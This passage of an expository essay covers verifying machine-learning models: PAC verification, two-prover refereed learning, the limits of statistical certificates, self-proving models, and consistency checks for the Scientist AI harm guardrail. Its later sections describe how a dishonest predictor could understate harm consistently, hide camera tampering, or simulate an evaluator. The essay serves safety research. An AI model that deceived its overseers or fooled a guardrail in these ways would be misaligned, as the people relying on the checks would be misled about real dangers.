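A buyer who knows that a model's error rate is 15% still doesn't know whether that is good. The task may be so hard that no similar model does better, or the seller may have trained this model badly. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) defines PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification to settle this. The verifier has to be confident that the model's error rate is at most ε above the lowest rate that any model in a fixed class achieves.

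The verifier can estimate the proposed model's error rate from a sample. Estimating the lowest error rate in the class is harder, because it depends on every model in the class. If some model in the class makes no errors, the lowest rate is zero, so the verifier only has to check that the proposed model makes very few errors.

Goldwasser and colleagues show how a prover can help in other cases. Suppose each diagnostic rule in a class classifies patients as ill if the level of some substance in their blood is at or above a cutoff. Suppose also that 10% of all patients are ill with a level below 50, and 10% are healthy with a level of 50 or more. A cutoff of 50 misclassifies both groups, so its error rate is 20%. Any lower cutoff still misclassifies the whole second group, and any higher cutoff still misclassifies the whole first group. Every rule in the class therefore has an error rate of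 at least 10%, so the cutoff of 50 has at most twice the lowest possible error rate. The prover only has to specify the two groups, and the verifier can check their sizes with a modest sample.

If patients are divided into d categories, each with its own cutoff, the prover states the sizes of two groups for each category. The verifier tests whether its sample fits the whole list of sizes, rather than measuring each group separately. This takes roughly √d labelled samples, while learning good cutoffs without a prover takes a number proportional to d. For 10,000 categories, the verifier needs some multiple of 100 samples, compared with some multiple of 10,000 for learning.

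The saving can't be larger than this. A class's VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way, and in the example it is d. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) proves that for every class of VC dimension d the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples, even if the prover knows the population perfectly. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) gives a protocol that matches this bound for one class, the rules that output yes inside k intervals of a line and no elsewhere. Goldwasser and colleagues construct classes for which a verifier that may output only models from the class needs almost as many samples as a learner.

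A prover can also help when the verifier has only random labelled examples but learning seems to require the labels of chosen inputs, as it does for some classes. In one of Goldwasser and colleagues' protocols, the verifier asks the prover for these labels and includes some inputs whose labels it already knows, as a check. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to more classes, including functions that depend on only k of their input bits. For these functions, the number of examples the verifier needs depends on k but not on the total number of bits.

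Gur and colleagues also show why the honest prover should be required to be efficient. If the prover can have unlimited computing power and each input has one fixed label, a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class. This doesn't contradict Mutreja and Shafer's bound, because their setting allows the same input to occur with different labels.

A company can prove that it ran the agreed training program and still deliver a poor model, because the data were bad or the training got stuck. A PAC verifier would reject that model even though the proof of correct computation is valid. The verifier doesn't have to trust the company's data, but it needs some reliable labelled data of its own.

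For large neural networks, nobody may be able to find the best model in the class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define a version in which the model must perform nearly as well as a specified algorithm does on average. They give protocols that reduce the number of samples needed for some algorithms that learn from statistics of the data.

### Two competing provers

Some labels are so expensive that even 1/g of them is too many. To check a prediction of how two proteins interact, a laboratory may have to make and purify the proteins and examine them with an electron microscope. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) shows that one such experiment can be enough for a referee to determine which of two models is more accurate, if the referee questions two provers and at least one of them is honest.

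In the simplest version, the referee sends both provers a random sample of inputs. Each prover reports the two models' outputs and the true answers. If the reports agree, they must be right, because one of the provers is honest. If they differ, the referee checks one disputed value and then relies only on the prover who was right. To compare the models' error rates to within η, the referee needs about 1/η² inputs but at most one check. With a single prover, it would need about 1/η labelled examples of its own.

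A random sample of inputs isn't enough to tell which of two models is more accurate if they differ only on rare inputs. Suppose the models answer yes-or-no questions and disagree on 1,000 of 2^100 possible inputs. If one is right on 700 of those and neither makes any other errors, it makes 300 errors and the other makes 700. But a random sample of any practical size would almost certainly include none of the inputs on which they disagree.

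Canetti and colleagues solve the problem with another splitting protocol. One prover states the number of disagreements among all inputs and in each half of them. If the total is false, the number for at least one half is false too, and the other prover points to that half. They repeat this on the chosen half until one input is left, which the referee checks. This takes 100 rounds for 2^100 inputs. The referee always catches a lie because the other prover knows where it is and chooses the path, whereas the auditor in the audit described earlier followed a random path and usually missed a small lie.

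The referee can use such verified counts to draw random disagreements. If there are 1,000 disagreements, it puts all inputs in order, picks a random number from 1 to 1,000, and asks for the disagreement at that position. If it picks 412, it checks the answer with a verified count showing that 411 disagreements come before that input. After about 1/ε² draws, the referee can choose a model whose error rate is very likely at most 1 + ε times the better model's. If some errors are worse than others, the guarantee weakens to a factor of 3 + ε.

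This precision requires the referee to be able to look up the probability of any given input, so samples from a real population aren't enough. The honest prover may also need exponential time to find the rare inputs on which the models disagree. Canetti and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, this is unavoidable in general, even if everyone can read the models' circuits. The provers can be efficient in special cases, such as when each model depends on only a few known bits of its input.

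The referee also has no protection if both provers tell the same lie, because it finds no disagreement to check. Canetti and colleagues argue that provers with opposing interests often have reason to be truthful, and note that one company already uses a related protocol in this way for delegated computations. Two model developers competing for a contract might have opposing interests, but an owner and an auditor whom the owner pays might not.

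## What does a certificate establish about inputs nobody has tested?

Customers will mostly ask a model questions that no auditor has tried. An exact algebraic proof covers all of those questions, but only for the condition it proves. A statistical proof puts an upper bound on how often the model fails, but doesn't establish whether it will fail on any particular question.

### Every input or an average

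Call an input bad if the model violates the stated condition on it. (For consistency, an "input" here is a combination of questions, such as those in one instance of the four-point condition.) The two kinds of certificate support different conclusions:

- After an exact proof, the client may conclude that no input in the domain is bad.
- After a statistical proof, the client may conclude that a random input from a particular source is bad with probability at most ε.

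In both cases, the soundness error limits the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim. This chance comes from the verifier's coin tosses, not from the choice of input, so a soundness error of one in a trillion doesn't mean that the model may be bad on one input in a trillion. If even one input is bad, the exact claim is false, and the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − 10^-12.

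An exact proof therefore covers inputs whether or not anyone has tested them. In the sum-check example, the verifier evaluated the formula only at (5, 3), which isn't an ordinary input, and still reached a conclusion about all four ordinary inputs. An exact proof would also expose the one bad row among 2^100 in Emerson's construction, whereas a statistical certificate would allow it at any practical tolerance, because a random row has only an 8 × 10^-31 chance of being bad. Someone who trains or modifies a model can also give it behaviour that appears only on inputs with a particular trigger, which input-output tests can easily miss.

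An exact proof guarantees only the condition it proves, so a predictor that passes can still be badly calibrated. The size of an inconsistency doesn't measure miscalibration either. In an example from *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026), the answers are on average 3/16 from the nearest coherent set. An auditor who reported that distance as the miscalibration would claim three times as much miscalibration as the answers can prove.

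### What a tolerance allows

Suppose a certificate limits a model's failure rate to 0.1%. Over 100 million uses, the model can fail 100,000 times, and the failures need not be spread evenly. If one use in a thousand is a question about children's doses of a certain medicine, the model can answer every one of those questions wrong and still meet the limit, provided it fails on nothing else.

An auditor who tests 4,603 random inputs and finds no failures can certify, with a 1% error probability, that the model fails on at most 0.1% of inputs. A kind of question that makes up one in a million uses has less than a 0.5% chance of appearing in that sample, but it comes up about 100 times in 100 million uses.

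Claims about robustness have the same weakness. Couteau and colleagues describe an audit in which each record is a pair, an input and a slightly altered copy, and the rule marks the pair 1 if the model's two answers differ. They note that this certifies average robustness to the alterations the generator produces, not robustness to every permitted alteration. If one typing error in 10,000 changes the model's answer, the model is 99.99% robust by this measure, but an attacker who tries 50,000 random typing errors has a more than 99% chance of finding one that changes the answer.

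What a proof of approximate consistency allows depends on its distance measure. Suppose the tolerance is 0.001 and the predictor answers 100 million questions.

| Distance measure | What the certificate still allows |
|---|---|
| Largest change to any one answer | Every answer is off by 0.1 percentage points |
| Average change over the questions people ask | 200,000 answers are off by 50 percentage points, all on one subject |
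| Average change, weighted by how likely the joint distribution makes each condition | Any answer at all about conditions that together have a probability of 0.1% or less |

Of these three, only the limit on the largest change gives a guarantee about each untested question, and that guarantee weakens when a client combines many answers. Suppose a machine has to run for 1,000 hours, and for each hour the predictor gives a 99.9% chance that the machine keeps running if it has run so far. Multiplying these answers gives 0.999^1000, or a 37% chance that it runs the whole time. But with a tolerance of 0.001, the joint distribution behind the certificate could put each hour's chance at 99.8%, which gives 13.5% for the whole time. The verifier would then accept a predictor that gives 13.5% when asked directly about all 1,000 hours. It could also accept a second predictor that gives the same hourly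 answers but 100% for the direct question.

Exact consistency rules out such contradictions, but rounding usually breaks it.

### When real inputs differ from audited ones

A statistical certificate also depends on where the inputs came from. The total variation distance τ between two sources is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. "The model fails on this input" is an event, so

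real failure rate ≤ audited failure rate + τ.

This argument is enough to prove the bound that Couteau and colleagues use to extend a certificate from generated inputs to a real population. If the owner claims a rate of σ and passes an audit with the larger tolerance ε_f, the real rate is within ε_f + τ of σ. They write the bound with the smaller tolerance ε_c, but a successful audit gives evidence only against rates more than ε_f away from the claim. With a certified limit of 0.1% and a distance τ of 0.01, the model could fail on 1.1% of real inputs, or 1.1 million times in 100 million uses.

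Failure rates within a group are more sensitive. Let c be the probability that a generated input comes from the group, and a the probability that it comes from the group and the model fails on it. Let c′ and a′ be the corresponding probabilities in the real population. Then

a′/c′ − a/c = (a′ − a)/c′ + (a/c) × (c − c′)/c′.

Since a and c each change by at most τ, and a/c is at most 1, neither term on the right can be larger than τ/c′. If the group's share of the generated inputs is at least β, its real share c′ is at least β − τ. The two failure rates therefore differ by at most

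2τ / (β − τ).

For τ = 0.01 and a group that makes up 5% of inputs, the bound is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5, so it would allow a group with a certified failure rate of 10% to have a real rate of 60%.

The largest possible difference is actually τ/β, which is 0.2 here and smaller than the bound. To reach the bound, the group's failures would have to rise by 0.01 while its total share fell by 0.01. Its successes would then have to fall by 0.02, which is more than a distance of 0.01 allows.

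Suppose 5% of a bank's customers write in Welsh, and the model answers every generated Welsh question correctly. Suppose also that a fifth of the real Welsh questions use a dialect the generator never produces, and the model gets all of those wrong. If the two sources otherwise match, the distance between them is only 0.01, but the failure rate on Welsh questions is 20% for real ones and zero for generated ones, a difference of 0.2. Couteau and colleagues warn that generated data may represent small groups poorly.

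Their protocols don't measure τ, and measuring it can be hard. Suppose 2^100 possible inputs are split randomly into two halves, and each of two sources picks uniformly from its own half. The distance between the sources is 1, the maximum. But a million samples from each would almost certainly contain no repeated input, so they would give no sign that the sources differ. Without independent evidence about τ, the certificate applies only to generated inputs.

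Audits on real data can also fail to generalise. Couteau and colleagues mention reported cases of owners fitting their models to a biased set of evaluation inputs and getting results that didn't hold for other inputs. A proof that the owner calculated the model's score correctly doesn't prevent this, because the owner may have chosen favourable data, measures or settings. An attacker is an extreme case of a changed source. One who sends the same bad input every time is at a distance of nearly 1 from ordinary customers, so the bound gives no information.

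Exact proofs avoid all of this because their claims don't depend on where inputs come from. The same is true of approximate consistency when it limits how much any answer can change.

### Inputs outside the domain

"Every input" means every input of the kind the claim describes. Emerson's circuits take strings of exactly n bits. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* defines its predictor as a function on a fixed family of questions of limited length, with answers stored to a fixed number of binary digits and no memory between questions. A proof about such a function doesn't cover a question longer than the limit. It also doesn't cover a model that remembers earlier questions, unless the whole conversation counts as part of the input.

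Customers also rarely use a model on its own. The company's software typically adds instructions to each question, and it may let the model search the web or run other programs. If the proven condition concerns each answer separately, it still holds when instructions are added, because the instructions and the question together are another input, as long as they fit within the length limit.

Consistency is easier to break because it relates answers to different questions. Suppose the software looks up a weather report before it passes on each question. For "Will it rain tomorrow?" it finds a report of an approaching storm, and the predictor answers 70%. For "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" it finds a report of clear skies, and the predictor answers 60%. Both answers can come from the same joint distribution, since they are conditional on different reports. But the customer, who doesn't see the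 reports, gets chances of rain and of a dry day that add up to 130%.

For a statistical certificate, added instructions change the source of inputs. If every real input starts with the company's instructions and no audited input did, τ is 1.

### Which model gave the answer

Companies often train a model further after releasing it, or store its weights in fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Either change produces a different circuit. Couteau and colleagues state that changing the model, the generator or the marking rule creates a new claim, which needs a new certificate.

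For statistical claims, a new model's certificate can build on the old model's. If the two models give different answers on a share λ of the inputs, the new model's failure rate is at most λ higher than the old one's. The owner can certify λ with the spot-checking protocol, using a rule that marks an input 1 when the models disagree on it. This doesn't work for exact consistency, because changing a single answer can make a consistent predictor inconsistent.

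A dishonest company could also obtain a certificate for one model and serve customers with another. It can rule out this suspicion by tying both proofs to the same commitment:

1. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It proves that the committed model meets the condition.
3. With every answer, it proves that the committed model produced that answer from the given input.

The third step could use the protocol for committed models from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. If the client's check misses a substituted answer with probability 10^-12, a company that substitutes 100 million answers has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of them goes undetected.

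*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) calls these proofs "proofs of inference". A client who gets a valid one from a consistent predictor knows that the answer fits the same joint distribution as the predictor's other answers, but not whether the answer is correct.

The client must also know the complete input, including any instructions the company added. A company that wants to keep its instructions secret could commit to them as well, and prove that the input was those instructions followed by the client's question. The proof would still not establish that a web page in the input was accurate.

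### Proving each answer as the model gives it

If a client can check an answer directly, it doesn't matter which model produced the answer or what software surrounded the model. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* develops this approach. A Self-Proving model answers a question x with y. A verifier then sends the model further questions over several rounds and accepts or rejects y. The verifier is a program rather than a trained model. Someone has written it for one type of problem and proved it sound.

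The guarantee has two parts with different scopes:

- For every input, every wrong answer and every prover, the verifier accepts with probability at most s.
- For a random input from a stated source, the model gives an answer that the verifier accepts with probability at least β.

Soundness therefore covers untested inputs, and only the model's success rate is an average. If customers start asking unusual questions, the verifier may reject more often, but its chance of accepting any given wrong answer is still at most s. Soundness and the success rate together imply that the model is right at least β − s of the time, because the verifier accepts at least a share β of all answers, and at most a share s are both wrong and accepted. Paradise (2026) sets this proof as an exercise in *Self-Proving Models*, an MIT lecture.

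The experiment in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* concerns the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. For 84 and 30 it is 6. A client can easily check that 6 divides both numbers, but must also rule out a larger common divisor. It is enough if the model supplies two more whole numbers, here −1 and 3, for which

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger. If the model wrongly answered 12, the client would see that 12 doesn't divide 30. If it answered 3, it couldn't supply multiples of 84 and 30 that add up to 3, because all such multiples are even. A verifier that makes these checks never accepts a wrong answer.

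The researchers trained a small language model with 6.7 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, drawn so that numbers with one, two, three and four digits were about equally common. They compared ordinary training with two methods for teaching the model to prove its answers. In transcript learning, an honest prover first answers the verifier's questions on many examples, and the model learns to reproduce the answer followed by the whole exchange. The annotated version adds intermediate calculation steps to those transcripts.

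| Training method | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.8% | none |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.7% |

Learning to prove its answers lowered the model's accuracy by about one percentage point. Over 100 million such inputs, the model in the last row would leave about 3.3 million answers unproved, and about 1.4 million of those would be wrong. That is 14 times the 100,000 failures that a statistical certificate with a 0.1% limit allows, but the client would know which 3.3 million answers not to rely on, whereas the statistical certificate doesn't identify any of the failures.

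Transcript learning needs an honest prover that is efficient enough to produce many examples. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* also proposes a method that doesn't need one. The model interacts with the verifier repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so the paper suggests starting with transcript learning.

The paper proves that transcript learning converges if the number of training examples is at least a constant multiple of (C/ε)², where C is the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the prover sends and ε is the acceptable share of unproved answers. Halving that share therefore takes up to four times as many examples. The theorem assumes that the model's rate of agreement with the honest prover is a concave function of its weights, meaning roughly that it has no local peak lower than its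 highest one. This assumption generally doesn't hold for neural networks.

The main restriction is that someone must be able to write a verifier for the question. Mathematics is the most favourable area, and the paper notes that its definition covers models that write proofs for proof checkers such as Lean. But no program can check today whether a forecast of tomorrow's weather is correct, and a request for a good essay has no single correct answer to check against.

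One could train the verifier instead of writing it. Paradise summarises what Anil and colleagues' work on prover–verifier games implies when the prover is also trained and each proof is a single message. If the verifier chooses its strategy first and the prover responds to it, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound proof systems. If both choose at the same time, some equilibria are useless. The verifier may ignore every proof while the prover sends nonsense, and neither gains by changing alone. Even when the verifier chooses first, soundness depends on training having reached an equilibrium, which a client would have to take on trust.

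People can also act as verifiers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies fallible reviewers who question a model about an answer. It examines whether earlier guarantees limit false acceptance for every strategy the prover might use, or only the average error over a set of tasks. The difference matters because a reviewer who is right 95% of the time on ordinary answers may do much worse against a model that has learned which arguments the reviewer finds convincing. The same caution applies when a language model acts as the verifier, as in *Trust but Verify*.

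A predictor's owner could, however, prove the consistency of its answers one at a time. The owner would commit once to a joint distribution, written as a table of counts, and prove that all the counts are nonnegative and that their total is positive. When a client asks for the probability of A given B, the owner would state the count for B and the count for A and B together, and prove both by sum-check. The client would check that the count for B isn't zero and that the ratio of the two counts is within a set tolerance of the predictor's answer. All the answers that pass would then fit one distribution within that tolerance, whichever model produced them. The owner wouldn't have to prove anything about answers to questions that no one asks. But each sum runs over every combination of the variables' values, so with 100 yes-or-no variables and no special structure in the distribution, the owner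 couldn't prove even one answer.

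## What does consistency contribute to the safety of a predictor?

Richardson and Bengio, who developed the consistency proof with two others, also belong to a group that wants to make AI safer by training a predictor to give honest probabilities. The group would use the predictor's estimates of harm to block dangerous actions. A predictor that is honest in their sense gives consistent answers, so a consistency check can expose some dishonest predictors. It can't expose all of them, because a predictor can understate every danger and still be perfectly consistent.

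### From honest predictions to blocked actions

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al.) describes a design called Scientist AI, whose predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given other statements. The standard for its answers is a posterior, the distribution that results from updating a prior (a distribution over possible explanations of the world) on a fixed set of data by Bayes' rule.

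A predictor is called honest if it is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". Its prior, data and class of models determine its answers, and the effects of giving an answer do not influence them. An honest predictor can still be wrong. Suppose two honest predictors start with probabilities of 50% and 0.1% that a new solvent is toxic, and both receive a test result that is nine times as likely if the solvent is toxic as if it is not. The first then gives a probability of 90%, and the second about 0.9%.

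Most text records what people claim, which may be false. The design therefore labels ordinary text with its source and date, and reserves plain factual statements for measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs. "The solvent is safe" in a brochure becomes "the manufacturer stated in 2025 that the solvent is safe". Whether the solvent is safe is then an unknown fact that helps explain what people have said about it. This is meant to stop the predictor from merely repeating what people say. The group specifies what the labelling must achieve but doesn't give an algorithm for it.

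A separate program, the guardrail, then decides whether to release an answer or allow an action. It gets the predictor's probability of a specified harm with and without the action, converts both to log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and blocks the action if the difference reaches a threshold. If the probability is 0.2 with the action and 0.05 without it, the difference is about 1.56, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the action.

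A trained predictor only approximates the posterior, and some approximations could be dangerous. Bengio and his co-authors argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous one:

1. The harms they consider require many coordinated errors. A guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, for example, would have to misjudge one harmful message after another, in conversations with many users.
2. Among predictors that fit the posterior equally well, very few make exactly those errors.
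3. Training never rewards a predictor for what happens after it gives an answer, so nothing directs training towards those few.

Their theorem puts this as

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit before training, and C limits how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Nobody can directly compute R or C in practice, so the argument depends on the reasons for thinking that both are small.

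The theorem also relies on the posterior's own estimates of danger, so it doesn't establish whether the data reveal the relevant hazards. The group has to assume separately that the many small risks the guardrail permits don't add up to a large one.

### Why honest answers are consistent but consistent answers may not be honest

All posterior probabilities come from one distribution, the prior updated on the data, so they are consistent. If a predictor's answers contradict each other, they can't all match a posterior, whatever the prior. A client can conclude this without knowing the prior, the data or the truth, so consistency is useful for questions whose answers nobody can grade. Bengio and his co-authors expect that a trained predictor will never be exactly consistent, so the check needs a tolerance.

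A consistent predictor is not necessarily safe. We can take any joint distribution over everything except harm and add harm as an independent event with probability 10^-9. The result is also a joint distribution, so a predictor that calculates all its answers from it passes every consistency check. But the guardrail never blocks anything, because the predicted probability of harm is 10^-9 whether the plan is to water a garden or to switch off a dam's flood alarms.

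Understating all harm by the same factor works less well against this guardrail. Suppose someone multiplies the probability of every harmful world by a small number k and rescales the distribution so that it sums to 1. This multiplies the odds of harm under every condition by k, so both log-odds fall by the same amount and their difference is still 1.56. A simpler guardrail that blocked any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would miss the danger. The log-odds version would also miss it if k were small enough, because the design replaces extremely small probabilities with a fixed minimum to avoid infinite log-odds.

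Consistency also complicates the argument that dangerous predictors are rare. For the chatbot, the group imagines 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If the guardrail's predictor had an independent 1% chance of misjudging each message, it would misjudge all 10,000 with probability 10^-20,000. They call the 1% illustrative and note that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But a consistent predictor's errors are far from independent. If it wrongly treats flattery as harmless, it can misjudge all 10,000 messages for that one reason, without contradicting itself. The risk then depends on how likely training is to produce that single mistake.

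### What it takes to understate one harm

Consistency does make it harder to understate a danger in one answer while answering related questions correctly. Suppose a predictor gives these answers about a plan:

- P(harm | plan) = 0.01
- P(step succeeds | plan) = 0.4
- P(harm | plan, step succeeds) = 0.5

The last two answers imply a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 that the step succeeds and harm follows. Harm might also occur if the step fails, so the total probability of harm is at least 0.2, which contradicts the answer of 0.01. Making the three answers consistent requires changing at least one of them by more than ten percentage points.

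To keep the answer close to 0.01, the predictor would have to lower the chance of success to about 0.02, or the chance of harm after success to about 0.025, or reduce both by less. Other answers might then have to change. For example, if the step requires a delivery that arrives with probability 0.8, and the step succeeds half the time when the delivery arrives, those two numbers also imply a success rate of 0.4, so lowering that rate would require changing at least one of them.

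These changes may eventually affect an answer that someone can check against records. If the step worked in 8 of 20 earlier attempts, a success rate of 0.02 isn't credible, because the probability of 8 or more successes would be only about 3 in a billion. Consistency can therefore connect a harm that nobody has observed to events that people have observed. But the understatement may also end up in an answer that nobody can check. If the harm takes decades to appear, there are no records yet to contradict a probability of 0.025 for harm after success.

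The same limit applies to explanations. Scientist AI includes a component that proposes intermediate statements, such as "the step succeeds", and the predictor assigns them probabilities. Bengio and his co-authors argue that an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion must violate consistency, and training penalises such violations. In the example, "harm is unlikely because the step will probably fail" doesn't justify an answer of 0.01 if the predictor gives failure a probability of 0.6, but it would if that probability were 0.98. The consistency check tests whether the conclusion follows from the stated probabilities, but those probabilities may be wrong.

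As the reactor accident example showed, a predictor can stay within a small tolerance in probability and still understate a rare danger a thousandfold. A certificate meant to support this guardrail would therefore have to limit errors in log-odds, because the guardrail's decisions are based on log-odds.

### Consistent answers from a dishonest predictor

A capable model may also contain accurate information about a danger but consistently report something else. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine during a catastrophe. The model may represent the tampering internally, but its predictions of the camera images don't reveal it.

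Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model of the world. The Scientist AI standard of honesty instead compares answers with the posterior from a given prior and dataset.

A developer might reward a system for answers that an evaluator judges correct. The system could earn the reward by reporting its own best guess or by reporting what the evaluator would conclude. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, a sufficiently capable system gives the same answers either way. The answers differ on questions the evaluator would get wrong, such as whether a program contains a flaw too subtle for a human engineer to find.

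Friedl and colleagues prove that if training doesn't distinguish between systems that perform equally well, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator, even if every evaluation during training was correct. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every system that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator.

A consistency check doesn't help if the simulated evaluator's beliefs are consistent. Suppose a flawed program causes an outage half the time and a sound one never does. The evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance of a flaw, but the probability is 60% in the system's own model of the world. To be consistent, the evaluator must predict a 1% chance of an outage, although the system's own model implies 30%.

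| | Flaw | Outage if flawed | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that simulates the evaluator | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Honest system | 60% | 50% | 30% |

Each row fits a joint distribution, so both systems pass.

People often contradict themselves about probabilities, so a system that imitated them closely might fail a consistency check. But penalising those failures in training could produce a system that still imitates people and only removes their contradictions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* raises a similar objection to proposals that use extra prediction tasks in training to discourage simulation. If simulating people is much simpler than reporting honestly, then a simulator modified to do badly on those tasks would also be simpler than honest reporting. This argument is about what could happen, and it includes no measurement of how often it does.

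Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to Scientist AI. Ward co-wrote both papers, and the two positions are partly compatible. Under its assumptions, the impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, whereas the Scientist AI group claims only that dangerous predictors are improbable. The theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator.

The Scientist AI design also requires a training objective on which the posterior scores better than any other predictor. Under such an objective, simulated answers that differ from the posterior would score worse than honest ones. But nobody can generally calculate the posterior, so researchers still have to show that a practical objective can distinguish these answers on questions people can't grade.

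### What a guardrail needs besides consistency

Records of outcomes can show whether a predictor is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often events happen. They help less with rare harms. If a plan causes harm once in 1,000 uses and the predictor puts the chance at 10^-9, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 uses will cause no harm. Nobody would run such trials for a catastrophe, so the best available evidence may be records of the intermediate steps and consistent answers from the predictor that connect those steps to the harm.

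The statements also need fixed meanings. Suppose the predictor treats "harm" as "harm that the cameras show". It can then be consistent, and even accurate about what the cameras show, while assigning a low probability of harm to a plan that causes harm and disables the cameras. Adding paraphrases to the specification would expose a predictor that interprets "harm" and "injury" differently, but not one that restricts both words to what the cameras show.

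Bengio and his co-authors expect such hidden meanings to be rare, because the ordinary meaning gives a shorter explanation of the many measurements, translations and claims that involve the same fact. They present this as an assumption that researchers should test. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the system attach the same meanings to their questions, so their theorem doesn't depend on misunderstandings.

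Some evidence has to come from the training process. The Scientist AI design prohibits any training signal that depends on the consequences of the predictor's answers. The group admits that the formal version of this requirement is hard to certify from a model's behaviour alone. Records of the data, the objective and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the model would be more direct evidence. In principle, a proof of correct computation could show that the owner followed a published training program on a fixed dataset, but not that C is small. Researchers could also search for dangerous predictors in many independent training runs. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

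When announcing a forecast can change the outcome, more than one forecast can be honest. If a predictor announces a 90% chance of a run on a bank, customers may rush to withdraw their money, while an announcement of 2% might keep them calm, so either forecast could be accurate once customers have heard it. Bengio and his co-authors propose having a separate program choose between such forecasts by explicit, audited rules, so that the predictor has no preference about the outcome.

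### Could training for consistency hide errors?

The group says that removing inconsistencies drives its training. Removing them can correct errors, but it can also remove the signs of errors. In the earlier example, the answers were 0.01, 0.4 and 0.5. If the last two are right, an auditor who sees all three has a clear warning that something is wrong.

Suppose training moves the predictor to the joint distribution that conflicts least with its three original answers, by Richardson and Halpern's measure with equal weight on each answer. That distribution gives the step a 29% chance of success and a 17% chance of harm after success, for a total probability of harm of 4.8%. The new answers are consistent, but the estimate of harm is still less than a quarter of the correct figure, and the warning has disappeared. Training has also changed the correct answer of 0.5 to a wrong one.

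Good data can prevent this. If extensive records support the figures of 0.4 and 0.5, training should give them much more weight and will mostly change the answer of 0.01. Without such evidence, training may change the more accurate answers instead. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, adjusting the answers made them more consistent under the chosen rule but no more accurate.

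An auditor can preserve some of the warning signs by saving the predictor's answers from before the adjustment and checking which ones changed. Reserving some types of questions for testing also helps, because training that removes contradictions among the answers to one set of questions may leave them in another. But if a predictor becomes consistent on every question, comparing its answers with each other can no longer reveal an error. The auditor then needs other evidence, such as outcomes, training records or the model's internal calculations.
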